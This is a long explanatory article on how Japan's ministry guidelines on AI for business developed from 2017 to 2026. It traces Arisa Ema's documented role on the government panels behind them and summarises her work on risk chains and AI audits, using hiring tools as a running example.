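# Arisa Ema and Japan's ministry AI guidelines, 2017 to 2026

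## The four guidelines and how they fit together

Between 2017 and 2024, two Japanese ministries issued four sets of voluntary guidelines on AI. The last merged the earlier three, and the ministries are still revising it. Arisa Ema has sat on several Japanese government panels on AI, including the one that discusses these guidelines. She works at the University of Tokyo in science and technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other.

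The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) covers telecommunications and took up AI through its work on networks. AI services, like other communications services, cross borders, so MIC wanted developers, users and governments in different countries to share one set of expectations. Japan proposed eight principles for AI research at a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016. MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* took the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as its model. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) took up AI later and had a more practical concern, which was how a company should carry out principles that others had already written.

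All four texts are soft law, rules that guide conduct without legal penalties. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) gives three reasons for this approach: Japan is counting on AI to make up for a shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. The ministries therefore set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Companies must still obey existing law on personal data, copyright and their own sectors. The strongest consequence the ministries warn of is that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate.

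### The three guidelines before the merger

MIC's expert body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, published the "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions" on 28 July 2017. The draft explains nine principles for developers, according to MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). Under the draft, developers should keep these principles in mind and, for example, test a risky system in a closed setting such as a laboratory before releasing it.

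MIC deliberately put the word "draft" in the title. Its Japanese text describes the document as material for talks on a guideline that countries would later share. Tsuchiya (2018), presenting it at a conference in Geneva, named the G7 and the OECD as the places for those talks. The draft never became a final Japanese guideline, and MIC and METI were still calling it a draft in March 2026.

A text for developers left a gap. An AI system's outputs, or even its program, may change as it learns in use, as the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) pointed out, so some matters fall to the people who run the system. Before MIC had finished its guidelines for them, the government as a whole adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI on 29 March 2019. This is a statement of values, resting on human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.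 Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* lists its seven principles:

- human-centric AI
- education and literacy
- privacy protection
- security
- fair competition
- fairness, accountability and transparency
- innovation

The Social Principles also call on companies to adopt and follow their own principles for developing and using AI. MIC's next text, the "AI Utilization Guidelines: Practical Reference for AI Utilization", was meant to help them do so. According to the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019), the guidelines came out on 9 August 2019 as an attachment to the Conference's yearly report. Their main readers are companies that provide AI services or use AI in their business. The guidelines explain ten principles and mark the points in a system's life at which a company should think about each one.

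METI's "Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles", version 1.1, followed in January 2022. MIC and METI's *Overview of the Draft AI Guidelines for Business* (2024) explains that the guidelines gave companies action targets, with hypothetical examples of firms meeting them. METI added no new principles. The targets follow a management cycle. A company analyses the benefits and risks of its AI, how society is likely to receive it, and how experienced the company is. It then sets goals, builds a management system to reach them, runs and evaluates that system, and returns to the analysis when circumstances change.

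The table below compares the principles in MIC's two texts with those in the 2024 merger. A dash means the text has no separate principle on the subject.

| Subject | AI R&D Guidelines (2017) | AI Utilization Guidelines (2019) | AI Guidelines for Business (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Ethics | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Human-centric |
| Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
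| Human control | Controllability | – | A point under Safety |
| Proper use | – | Proper utilization | A point under Safety |
| Data | – | Data quality | A point under Safety |
| Fairness | – | Fairness | Fairness |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy protection |
| Security | Security | Security | Ensuring security |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
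| Help for users | User assistance | – | A point under Human-centric |
| Systems working together | Collaboration | Collaboration | A point under Innovation |
| Education | – | – | Education/literacy |
| Competition | – | – | Ensuring fair competition |
| Innovation | – | – | Innovation |

The later guidelines dropped very little from the earlier ones. Human control was a separate principle in 2017 but not in 2019, and it returned in the merged text as a point under safety. Education, competition and innovation were added from the Social Principles.

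### How the ministries merged them

By early 2023, a company that wanted to follow official advice had three documents to read, from two ministries, all written before ChatGPT. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a new body of experts advising the government, issued a provisional paper on the issues AI raised. Iino (2024), a METI official, summarizes it in *AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0)* as backing wider development and use of AI, with "guardrails" against the risks. MIC and METI started from the council's paper and set up a joint secretariat to combine and update the three guidelines.

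On 28 June 2023 the Conference met online with MIC's AI Governance Study Group to discuss an outline of the new text. Ema attended. MIC's *Summary of Proceedings* (2023) is the best record of the differences the merger had to reconcile. Ochiai, a panel member, said that METI's guidelines explained how companies could check themselves, while the texts from MIC's panels covered risks and responses broadly and evenly but not at the level of daily practice. He wanted to keep the strengths of both. Takamura, the MIC official who answered for the secretariat, agreed that this was the main gain, since the new document could set out both what people owe to society and how to assess and manage it.

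Kozuka, another member, raised the harder problem of whom to address. The panel had debated this in 2019 and had stopped at business users, leaving out ordinary end users. He thought the debate had moved on, now that schools were arguing over how pupils should use ChatGPT. Yamakawa found the focus on generative AI too narrow, and pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model pursue a goal by itself.

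Jitsuzumi asked whether the document was a Japanese proposal to the G7 or something for Japan alone. Takamura described three layers. The G7 would agree on broad ideas through the Hiroshima AI Process, its 2023 effort on advanced AI. The OECD would then revise its principles, and Japan would implement both through the guidelines. These might therefore differ somewhat from American or European rules. Takamura added that the government had not given up on binding law, since the May paper provided for new measures where existing law fell short.

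He also said the secretariat would put together whatever it could publish that year, and that he expected people to find the result inadequate and ask for more discussion.

The drafting then went through panels and working groups at both ministries, which also sought comments from about 100 experts, companies and civic groups. The G7 finished its Hiroshima framework in December 2023, and the ministries worked the results into the draft they released that month. After a public consultation that opened in January 2024, they issued version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024.

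The merged guidelines are for any business or public body that develops AI, provides it to others or uses it in its work. Kozuka's point was not adopted. People who use AI outside work are still not covered, though businesses have duties towards them. Data suppliers are not covered either, and whoever receives the data is responsible for it.

MIC's two texts went into the common principles and the chapters for each kind of business. METI's went partly into a section on governance but mainly into a long appendix of action targets and worked examples. Another section, for the most advanced systems, is drawn from the Hiroshima results. The practical course for a company is to read the common part and the chapter on its own role, then work through the checklist and worksheets in the appendix, adapting them to its business.

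MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025) have no penalties, so their choice of verbs matters somewhat. They use "should" for respecting human rights and for avoiding harm to life, body and property. For fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, the usual wording is that it "is important" for a business to act. They use only "expected" for education, competition and innovation.

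### One duty in four texts: a company buys a hiring tool

Suppose a company buys software that scores job applications. Who owes an explanation, and to whom?

The 2017 draft placed the duty on the vendor. It said developers should pay attention to whether others can verify a system's inputs and outputs and whether anyone can explain its judgements. MIC noted that it was not asking developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data. The draft gave no role to the company buying the tool or to the applicant.

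The AI Utilization Guidelines also covered the buyer of an AI tool. As a business user, the buyer should keep records of the tool's inputs and outputs and consider whether it can explain the results. Under the separate principle of accountability, it should also make known its policy on using AI.

METI's guidelines shifted attention from the tool to the organisation around it. Under them, a company should be able to explain to outsiders how it manages AI and how each system is performing, and it should consider publishing an account of its governance. Such disclosure probably helps an investor or a business partner more than it helps someone whose application has been rejected.

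The merged guidelines divide the work by role. Iino's slides include a recruitment case in which one corporate group builds its own tool. The development department is the "AI developer", the systems and personnel development departments are the "AI provider", and the recruiters are the "AI business user". Applicants are "non-business users". When a company buys the tool instead, the vendor is usually both developer and provider. The vendor should document the system and tell the buyer about its limits, foreseeable risks and proper use. The buyer should tell the vendor what kind of explanation it will need to give.

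What the buyer owes the applicant is much more definite than before. In version 1.1, and again in version 1.2, a company that uses AI output to help evaluate a person should:

- notify that person that it is using AI
- follow the recommended procedures for accuracy, fairness and transparency
- have a human make a reasonable judgement, allowing for people's tendency to trust automated results too much
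- give an explanation if the person asks for one

The company should also, within reason, have a contact point for questions. A footnote in version 1.1 adds that a business should preferably respond, as far as necessary, when someone disadvantaged by an AI evaluation asks for information.

The merged text narrows one protection for vendors. It still does not necessarily call for disclosure of algorithms or source code, and it makes allowance for trade secrets, but it no longer lists training data as an exception. Businesses should give information on how they collected and labelled data, though they need not hand over the data itself.

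So the guidelines have gone from not mentioning the applicant to providing for a notice and, on request, an explanation. Enforcement is the weak point, because an applicant who never receives the notice may not know there is anything to ask about, and the guidelines provide no authority to complain to.

### Versions 1.1 and 1.2, and the AI Promotion Act

The ministries call the guidelines a living document and have kept revising them. After a minor update in November 2024, they published version 1.1 on 28 March 2025. MIC and METI's *FY2024 Update of the AI Guidelines for Business* (2025) shows that most of the changes are in the appendix. The ministries sorted risks into technical and social ones and matched each to the principles and to possible countermeasures. They added risks missing from the earlier text, such as job losses, over-reliance on AI and the concentration of data and profits.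 They also wrote more on generative AI and on how contracts can divide responsibility when something goes wrong. New case studies covered a start-up and the city of Kobe, because most of the earlier examples came from large companies.

Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, addressed the systems that Yamakawa had raised nearly three years earlier. It defines an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". It also defines physical AI, which covers systems such as mobile robots that sense and act in the physical world. The new risks include unintended actions by agents, more openings for attackers, and agents sending internal data to outside systems. According to MIC and METI's *FY2025 Update of the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), to address these risks the ministries advise companies to build in points for human judgement, give agents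 only the permissions and data they need, and regularly check what the agents have done. The ministries covered "agentic AI", in which several agents work together, only briefly, and left fuller discussion of definitions and risks for a later year.

Some other changes directly affect the hiring tool. The appendix now warns that when a large language model gives reasons for a decision, it is producing a plausible account, not describing how it reached the result. A recruiter who passes those reasons on to an applicant has therefore explained little. Version 1.2 also treats fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as developers' work, so a buyer that retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions takes on a developer's duties as well as a user's. The ministries moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, reasoning that technical properties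 alone cannot determine whether a result is discriminatory.

All this has made the document longer, and panel members worried about small firms and local governments reading it for the first time. METI prepared a guide to using the guidelines, and MIC prepared a simple chatbot for finding the relevant passages.

Between the two versions, Japan passed a statute to encourage AI research, development and use, usually called the AI Promotion Act. It became law in June 2025 and came fully into force that September. It sets no penalties for companies. Article 13 provides for government guidance, and on 19 December 2025 the government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted a guideline under it to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone involved in AI. The ministries' own guidelines are for a narrower audience of businesses and public bodies.

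The Act did not make the AI Guidelines for Business binding. Version 1.2 mentions the Act and the December guideline in its preface but still describes itself as non-binding soft law. Japan therefore has both the December guideline, which has a basis in statute, and the ministries' older, non-statutory one. The older one instructs companies to tell job applicants when they are using AI to assess them.

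## What committee records show of Ema's part

Ema has sat on panels behind three of the four guidelines, and she still belongs to the panel that discusses the revisions. It is much harder to establish what she did on them. MIC's summaries of four meetings she attended between June 2023 and March 2026 name the members who spoke, and Ema is not among them. The best evidence of her views is an unsigned remark from November 2023 that is probably hers.

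### MIC's panels, 2016 to 2019

Ema's personal website, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, lists her as a member of MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society in 2016, but the rosters list her on the Conference's subcommittee on R&D principles. The subcommittee began work in November 2016 and was tasked with preparing the draft that became the AI R&D Guidelines of 2017.

MIC's *Operating Policy of the Subcommittee on R&D Principles (Draft)* contains the first roster, which lists Ema among 36 people. The later roster, in MIC's *Operating Policy of the Subcommittee on R&D Principles (Revised)*, still includes her, but it omits Hiroshi Maruyama of the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks and adds a Google executive. MIC's *List of Members of the Conference toward AI Network Society and Its Subcommittees* lists Ema as a member of a second subcommittee, on impact assessment, but not of the Conference itself.

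Ema, then a project lecturer at the University of Tokyo, belonged to the subcommittee that prepared the 2017 draft. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University chaired it, and the other members included law professors, engineers, practising lawyers and executives from NEC, Fujitsu, IBM and Microsoft. One seat among nearly 40 is weak evidence of influence on any particular principle. The subcommittee's rules also did not guarantee a record of her contributions. They required MIC to post the handouts and to summarise closed meetings, but they did not require a written account of what members said at open ones.

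The AI Governance Study Group started in November 2018. According to MIC's *Operating Policy of the AI Governance Study Group* (2024), its job was to compile the guidelines on using AI and to follow up the international talks on the 2017 draft. The roster that accompanies the policy, dated April 2024, again lists Hirano as chair. Ema's website dates her membership from 2018, which would make her a member when the AI Utilization Guidelines came out in August 2019. The roster is too late to confirm this, so the source for her membership in 2019 is her own website.

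In the same period, Ema sat on the council that drew up the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI at the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's coordinating ministry. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2018) record her attendance on 5 September 2018, and its *Minutes of the Seventh Meeting* (2018) record it again on 6 November. Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired both this council and MIC's Conference, and several others, including Hirano, took part in both. Because the two groups shared so many people, it is hard to trace an idea that appears in both the Social Principles and MIC's guidelines to any one person.

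### No seat on METI's expert group

A different group of people produced METI's Governance Guidelines. Ema is not on the 2021 or December 2022 roster of METI's expert group on putting AI principles into practice. The chair, Toshiya Watanabe, was a professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, where Ema was an associate professor from April 2021. Their shared employer is not evidence that she contributed to the guidelines, though the two may well have discussed them as colleagues.

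### Three seats in the merger

Ema was much better placed in 2023, when the ministries began to merge the texts. She sat on the AI Strategy Council, whose May 2023 issues paper was the starting point, and on MIC's study group, which discussed the text. She also sat on the new study group that METI set up for the merged guidelines.

The council was the smallest of these bodies, with eight members on its 2023 roster. Its chair was Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, and the other members included a lawyer and the heads of Sony's research company and the cloud provider Sakura Internet. Ema therefore had more room to influence the issues paper than she would have had over a text that went through a panel of 30 or 40. But the paper came from the whole council, and her share in it is unknown.

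METI's study group had 18 members, again under Watanabe. Ema is on METI's *Roster of the Second Meeting of the Study Group on AI Guidelines for Business*. She is also on MIC's copy of the *Roster of the Study Group on AI Guidelines for Business*, which lists her post at Tokyo College, which she took up in November 2023.

Under that group, METI had an 11-member working group that included eight practising lawyers. METI's *Roster of the Working Group on AI Guidelines for Business* lists Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the AI Strategy Council, but not Ema. The working group was probably more involved in the guidelines' wording than the larger panels were. Officials from both ministries ran the secretariat, with PwC Consulting on MIC's side and Boston Consulting Group on METI's.

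On 7 November 2023 the AI Strategy Council spent part of a 40-minute meeting on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the draft guidelines. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Sixth Meeting of the AI Strategy Council* (2023) gives the members' remarks without names. One speaker said that the Hiroshima process and Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with very advanced, high-risk AI, while the two ministries' work and the United Nations discussions in which the speaker took part covered AI more broadly. The speaker said Japan needed to be clear about which technologies it had in mind and whether it was starting from risks, rights or the context of use. The speaker also said Japan should make its domestic approach consistent with the one it was promoting abroad.

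Ema joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI that year. Seven members attended the meeting, and the summary has seven remarks on this part of the agenda, so each member probably spoke once. The remark is therefore very likely Ema's, although nothing in the summary confirms it.

It is unclear whether the remark changed the text. Hideki Murai, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, closed the meeting by promising to review the guidelines in light of members' opinions. Version 1.0 separates the two scopes, with principles for AI in general and a further section for the most advanced systems. But MIC had been planning since June to incorporate the G7's results into the guidelines, and the ministries could easily have chosen this structure without the remark.

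Ema was also present on 21 December, when the council received the draft guidelines at a 25-minute meeting in the prime minister's office. She apparently missed the joint meeting of the two ministries' study groups on 14 March 2024, which went through the results of the public consultation and the near-final text. She belonged to both groups, but MIC's *Summary of Proceedings* (2024) lists her under neither. Four others from METI's group of 18 were absent. Those present left the final changes to Sudo and Watanabe.

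The AI Strategy Council approved version 1.0 without changes on 19 April 2024, the day the ministries published it. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Eighth Meeting of the AI Strategy Council* (2024) describes a meeting by circulation, in which members receive papers and do not gather. It lists all eight members as attending, so Ema took part in the formal approval, but it contains no discussion.

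### The revisions, 2025 and 2026

Ema was no longer a member of METI's study group by its sixth meeting. The *Roster of the Sixth Meeting of the Study Group on AI Guidelines for Business*, on the site of the government-affiliated Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), does not list her, and neither does METI's *Roster of the Ninth Meeting of the Study Group on AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). Her website gives her membership as "2023-" with no end date, which seems to be out of date.

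Ema has therefore taken part in the revisions mainly through MIC's study group. The group grew from 24 members in April 2024 to 32 in MIC's *Members of the AI Governance Study Group* (2025). SoftBank, Rakuten, Amazon Web Services and Facebook's Japanese company gained seats. Ema is still among the 32 in the August 2026 edition of MIC's *Members of the AI Governance Study Group* (2026).

Ema attended both of MIC's meetings on version 1.1. MIC's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025) for the first, on 18 February 2025, records only that members held a discussion. MIC's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025) for the second, on 7 March, is much fuller and identifies the speakers. Version 1.2 had three meetings. Ema attended the first, on 2 December 2025, where members discussed the risks of AI agents, according to MIC's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025). She is not on the attendance list for 16 February 2026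 in MIC's *Summary of Proceedings* (2026), but she attended the final meeting on 12 March, according to MIC's *Summary of Proceedings* (2026).

Ema also attended the meeting on 4 February 2025 at which the AI Strategy Council and a separate panel on AI law approved the interim report that preceded the AI Promotion Act. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Joint Meeting of the AI Strategy Council and AI System Study Group* (2025) lists her as present but labels every speaker except the chair and the ministers as "member".

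The table covers ten meetings. The numbers in the last column count everyone who attended as a member, including chairs and stand-ins.

| Date | Who met | Ema present? | Members' remarks in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2023 | MIC's Conference and study group | Yes | 10 of 36 named as speaking, not Ema |
| 7 November 2023 | AI Strategy Council | Yes | No names; one remark probably Ema's |
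| 14 March 2024 | Both ministries' panels | No | Speakers named |
| 19 April 2024 | AI Strategy Council | By circulation | None |
| 4 February 2025 | AI Strategy Council and AI law panel | Yes | No names, except the chair's |
| 18 February 2025 | MIC's Conference and study group | Yes | None |
| 7 March 2025 | MIC's Conference and study group | Yes | 5 of 32 named as speaking, not Ema |
| 2 December 2025 | MIC's study group | Yes | 11 of 28 named as speaking, not Ema |
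| 16 February 2026 | MIC's study group | No | Speakers named, except for some chat comments |
| 12 March 2026 | MIC's Conference and study group | Yes | 7 of 36 named as speaking, not Ema |

### Why silence in the minutes proves little

These summaries record no remarks from most members. Even for the February 2026 meeting, which had the highest share of recorded speakers, the summary includes remarks from only 11 of the 24 members present. MIC describes what it publishes as the "main" questions and answers, so a member may have spoken without being recorded.

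Much of the work took place outside the meetings. In June 2023 the secretariat proposed revising the guidelines through a mailing list of members and officials, which would serve as a kind of standing meeting. According to MIC's record, two members asked the secretariat to consider other tools, and one of them named Slack and Teams. Sudo encouraged everyone to send questions and opinions to the secretariat or to the whole list. The outline of the new text went to members only. The meeting summaries would not include anything Ema wrote to the list or told an official privately.

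The same was true of the later revisions. The secretariat told the February 2026 meeting that it had considered more than 150 comments and other inputs for version 1.2, and MIC's summary does not attribute them individually. Hirano also read out comments from the meeting's online chat. He named the writers of some, but two comments, one on international consistency and one on the word "guardrail", have no name attached. Before each of the three main versions was released, members left any last changes to the chairs.

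For some other members, we can at least compare a remark with a later change. Satoshi Narihara, a legal scholar at Kyushu University, said on 7 March 2025 that what counts as discrimination depends largely on social context. Version 1.2 moved discriminatory output out of the technical risks for much the same reason. But Narihara had also said that he could accept the existing classification, so he had not quite asked for the change.

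Hiroaki Sakuma of the AI Governance Association, an industry body, asked in December 2025 for the guidelines to spell out control over which databases an AI agent can access. Version 1.2 advises companies to limit an agent's permissions and data. Here too, it is uncertain whether the request led to the advice, because Sakuma acknowledged that the secretariat had already mentioned authorisation in its slides.

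These two connections are about the strongest that the minutes can support for anyone, and neither is proven. For Ema there is only the unsigned remark of November 2023.

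## What Ema has said and written about the guidelines

Ema has published a good deal on how companies can act on AI principles, but very little on the four documents. Her most direct comment is in a March 2023 working paper, which gives one sentence to MIC's 2017 draft and a footnote to METI's Governance Guidelines. She does not appear to have published an assessment of the AI Guidelines for Business. Her other work addresses many of the same problems as the guidelines without assessing them.

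### Workshops on the IEEE's draft, 2017

In the spring of 2017, while she sat on the MIC subcommittee preparing the AI R&D Guidelines, Ema was also collecting Japanese opinions on "Ethically Aligned Design", ethics guidance for people who design AI and autonomous systems. The IEEE, an international engineering association, had published the first version, with contributions from more than 150 people, and planned technical standards to go with it. Ema and Katsue Nagakura organised workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo between 21 April and 3 May to gather Japanese views for an IEEE meeting in Austin, Texas, that June.

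The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan: Comments from Participants* (2017) lists 44 participants. Twenty-three were academics, split almost evenly between computing and the humanities and social sciences. Six came from the public sector, five from industry, five from the media and five from elsewhere. The organisers transcribed the discussions, sorted the remarks by topic and gave everyone ten days to correct or add to them. They chose to list the comments separately rather than combine them into a joint view, so the workshops reached no common conclusion. Each comment is labelled only with the type of speaker, so readers cannot tell whether any are Ema's.

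Participants raised questions that MIC's panels also faced. Someone from the public sector asked whether the developer is the person who writes the algorithm or the one who trains it on data. MIC and METI were still working on that question in 2026, when they classed fine-tuning as developers' work. A scholar in the humanities and social sciences wanted the IEEE to set out each topic separately for developers, operators, users and others. A reply from the same group of scholars warned that this might blur who was responsible. The merged guidelines later divided duties by role, much as the first scholar had wanted.

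Much of the argument was about whether anyone would follow voluntary guidance. Sceptics said that engineers had no incentive to help write it and that industry would adopt only something looser. One public-sector participant thought companies were staying away because a heavy duty to explain their systems would hurt them. Several people from industry were more positive, saying that a recognised framework would make it easier to work with clients and that a strict standard could favour a firm whose technology met it. Someone from industry warned that yearly audits might be too slow for AI, a problem Ema returned to in 2023.

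Workshop participants hardly mentioned MIC's draft. One scholar remarked that "the MIC report" treated AI as existing technology, whereas the IEEE's text also covered human-level AI, which nobody had yet seen. It is unclear which report the scholar meant. MIC published its draft nearly three months after the last workshop, so participants cannot have been discussing the published version.

Another series of workshops covered the second version of the IEEE's "Ethically Aligned Design". Ema and Nagakura grouped its 13 chapters into six themes and invited guests to speak on related issues (*IEEE "Ethically Aligned Design"*, 2018). *Design dialogue and community to discuss IEEE "Ethically Aligned Design"* (Ema, Nagakura and Kudo, 2018) gives the goals of the series as understanding the text and building a network of AI researchers, social scientists, companies and policy makers.

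### The 2020 interview

Ema's clearest criticism of Japan's approach is in an interview with the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada ahead of her visit there in February 2020. She said that Japan had started discussing AI governance and ethics "quite early", and mentioned the 2017 guidelines and her seat on the committee behind them. She did not assess the guidelines' content. She complained that interest in AI centred more on economic innovation in Japan than in Western countries. She said attention to inclusion and sustainability was still weak, although both are part of the basic philosophy of the Social Principles.

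As an example, she said that women made up 13.8% of the members who created the Social Principles, a group she had belonged to, compared with 43.1% for the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Her slides *AI Governance: From Principles to Practice*, on MIC's website, repeat the comparison but give the European figure as 42.1%. The same slide gives 56.9% for men, so 42.1% is almost certainly a typing error.

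By these figures, the Japanese council was overwhelmingly male, far more so than its European counterpart. The Japanese percentage probably represents only a few women, since four among 29 members would produce it. If five had been women, it would have been about 17%, still far below the European figure.

Counting the women on each body does not show whether they influenced the text, or whether a more balanced council would have written different principles. It also leaves out other kinds of inclusion, such as whether disabled people or people from outside the big cities had a say. Ema called such biases a social problem that Japan had to tackle, rather than blaming AI policy alone, and noted that the country ranked lowest in the G7 in the *Global Gender Gap Report 2020*.

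She also described two hiring-related scandals from 2019. In August it emerged that a recruitment company had sold data on students and other users to client companies. In November a University of Tokyo project associate professor, who was also a director of an AI company, posted racist remarks about the company's recruitment policy and then claimed that machine learning had produced them. Three academic machine-learning groups responded with a statement that machine learning is only a tool to assist human decisions.

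### The Risk Chain Model, 2020

Hiring is also the worked example in the Risk Chain Model, which Ema developed with Takashi Matsumoto of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu. In *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services*, Matsumoto and Ema (2020) argue that a company that uses general guidance such as MIC's as a simple checklist may lose sight of the risks that matter most for its own service. An unfair result can also come from the data, the algorithm and the person reading the output all at once. In Japan, different firms often supply the data, the model and the service, so they need a way to discuss the risks together.

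Matsumoto and Ema borrow partly from accounting. To prevent fictitious sales from entering its books, a company might check the customer's credit, confirm that the goods exist, have the customer inspect them and verify the balance owed. Any one check may miss something, so the company uses all four. The Risk Chain Model applies the same idea to AI in five steps:

1. Sort the possible risk factors into three layers: the AI system, the service provider and the users.
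2. Write scenarios of what could go wrong, and rank them by impact and likelihood.
3. Pick out the factors that contribute to a scenario.
4. Link these factors in the order in which they come into play. This is the risk chain.
5. Choose controls along the chain, preferring those that are effective, affordable and easy to manage.

In the example, a fictional global company builds a tool to screen application forms. The tool learns from past forms and results, and the company updates it daily. It passes or fails each applicant and highlights the keywords that affected the result. A recruiter consults this output and makes a decision, which the head of personnel approves. The company expects 70% of the applicants whom the tool passes to receive job offers.

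Matsumoto and Ema list seven scenarios for this tool. They link five to principles in MIC's AI Utilization Guidelines, while the other two came from the person evaluating the case. The top scenario is that the tool makes incorrect predictions for people of a particular country, region, race, gender or age. They trace it through 11 factors, each with at least one possible control:

| Layer | Factor | What can go wrong | Possible control |
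|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Data balance | The training data is biased | Adjust the ratio of, for example, men to women |
| AI system | Generalization | The algorithm judges unfairly | Remove inputs such as gender and nationality |
| AI system | Interpretability | Nobody knows why the tool judged as it did | Show which inputs mattered most |
| AI system | Traceability | Nobody can check past judgements | Keep records, including comparisons between groups |
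| Service provider | Fairness | Standards vary from person to person | Write down the fairness concerns and circulate them |
| Service provider | Transparency | A tendency against one group stays hidden | Tell recruiters about the tendency |
| Service provider | Consensus | Recruiters do not know what to watch for | Agree on accuracy, precautions and responsibilities |
| Users | Human autonomy | Recruiters rely too much on the tool | Decide not to depend on it excessively |
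| Users | Expectation | Recruiters are unaware of a negative tendency | Confirm the tool's accuracy and the precautions |
| Users | Controllability | An unclear process leaves discrimination uncorrected | Settle who has authority over the final decision |
| Users | Proper use | The final selection is unfair | Check for discrimination before deciding |

The company does not have to adopt every control. If it cannot get enough data on a small community, for instance, it can put more effort into the recruiters' checks.

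The model adds to MIC's ten principles a way to rank the risks of a particular service, connect their causes and decide who should act on each. MIC put explainability under transparency, but Matsumoto and Ema distinguish between making the basis of an AI model's judgement visible, which is a technical job, and explaining it in terms people can understand, which depends on the service provider.

The case is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that the method reduces discrimination. The method also does little for applicants. The "user" in the model is the recruiter, and none of the controls is specifically about telling applicants that the company uses AI. The 70% target covers only people the tool lets through. If the tool wrongly rejects someone, the company is unlikely to find out, and Matsumoto and Ema acknowledge that there is not enough data to examine such errors.

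The slides on MIC's website, which date from July 2021 or later, contain a longer version of the hiring case, with 16 scenarios. The additions include false applications, changing trends in recruitment and damage to the company's reputation. By then Ema's research group had also published cases on other systems, including an unstaffed convenience store and a tool for predicting reoffending.

### The working paper of March 2023

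Ema wrote *Challenges and Prospects for AI Governance* (2023) shortly before Japan hosted the G7 and the ministries began merging their guidelines. She presents MIC's draft as the start of an international discussion that produced the OECD and G20 principles. She writes that Japan proposed the draft in 2016, apparently conflating the principles it put forward at Takamatsu with the text MIC published a year later.

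Ema cites METI's Governance Guidelines in a footnote as an example of guidance on how companies should govern AI. They are among many non-binding methods and tools she lists, including a Canadian impact assessment and a Singaporean testing kit. She does not evaluate METI's text itself. She writes that such tools help businesses, but there are so many that a business may not know which to rely on. They may also duplicate rules and management systems that already exist in its sector. In another footnote she notes that MIC's 2022 report compared 67 guidelines from foreign and international bodies and 22 from Japan.

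She thought Japan had particular reason to worry about this because many Japanese companies sell to other companies, so a single AI service may depend on a long chain of suppliers. If each customer demands a different method of governance, the vendor has to satisfy them all. Start-ups often cannot spare people for internal audits or a complaints desk. To avoid extra checks, some companies might deny using AI. If governments bought only from companies that had AI principles, the principles would become a barrier to entry, which Ema called ironic because they are meant to support an inclusive society.

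Ema's remedy was to make different frameworks interoperable enough that a company would not have to start again for each one. She did not ask MIC and METI to merge their guidelines. The merger addressed a small, domestic version of the problem she described, but the ministries had obvious reasons of their own for it.

In the paper, Ema also argues for soft law. She cites METI's work on "agile governance", in which government and companies keep revising their rules as technology changes. But she doubts that companies can keep up with laws and standards that change so quickly, and sees non-binding frameworks as one answer. She does not think trial and error suits every field, because people expect medicine and transport to be safe from the start, while software firms can release an imperfect product and fix it later.

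Ema ends with an anecdote about her project, which interviewed nearly 40 experts and held a two-day workshop to prepare recommendations for the G7. After the participants had broadly agreed on the content, they added "as far as possible" in two places. She describes this as part of how people with different values reach agreement. The ministries' guidelines contain similar wording, for instance on contact points for people evaluated with AI.

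### Recommendations on AI audits, 2023

METI's Governance Guidelines leave a company to set its own goals and evaluate its own systems. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) examined what independent checks could add, in response to the argument that voluntary principles do not deal with risk well enough. Three of the group's six members worked for Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, which could gain business from AI audits, though the group was frank about their difficulties.

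An auditor can examine the AI system or the organisation behind it. Ema and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that judges application forms and interview recordings. An audit of the system would cover the model, the training data, the servers and the cameras that record the interviews, as well as whether job seekers know that the company uses AI. An audit of the organisation would cover whether management has an AI policy, whether recruiters step in when the rules require it, and whether the technical staff release only versions that meet the accuracy threshold.

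Inside the company, the department that runs the tool comes first, a risk management department keeps a check on it, and an internal audit department verifies the work of both. An external auditor with no conflict of interest can give another opinion. A company that has only bought the tool may also need an audit of how it uses the results.

External audits mostly happen after development. The group thought audits might also need to cover the planning stage, when a company decides whether the service is appropriate. If a tool keeps learning, the version in use may differ from the one audited, so auditors may need to check it more than once a year.

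In September 2023 Japan had no law requiring audits of hiring tools, and there were no standard procedures or qualifications for AI auditors. Companies therefore had little reason to pay for an audit, and auditors had little reason to take the work because they might be liable for mistakes. The group recommended designing a system for AI audits, training people to carry them out and updating the methods as technology changes. The system would have to specify who pays when an audit covers several firms. The group did not ask the government to make audits compulsory.

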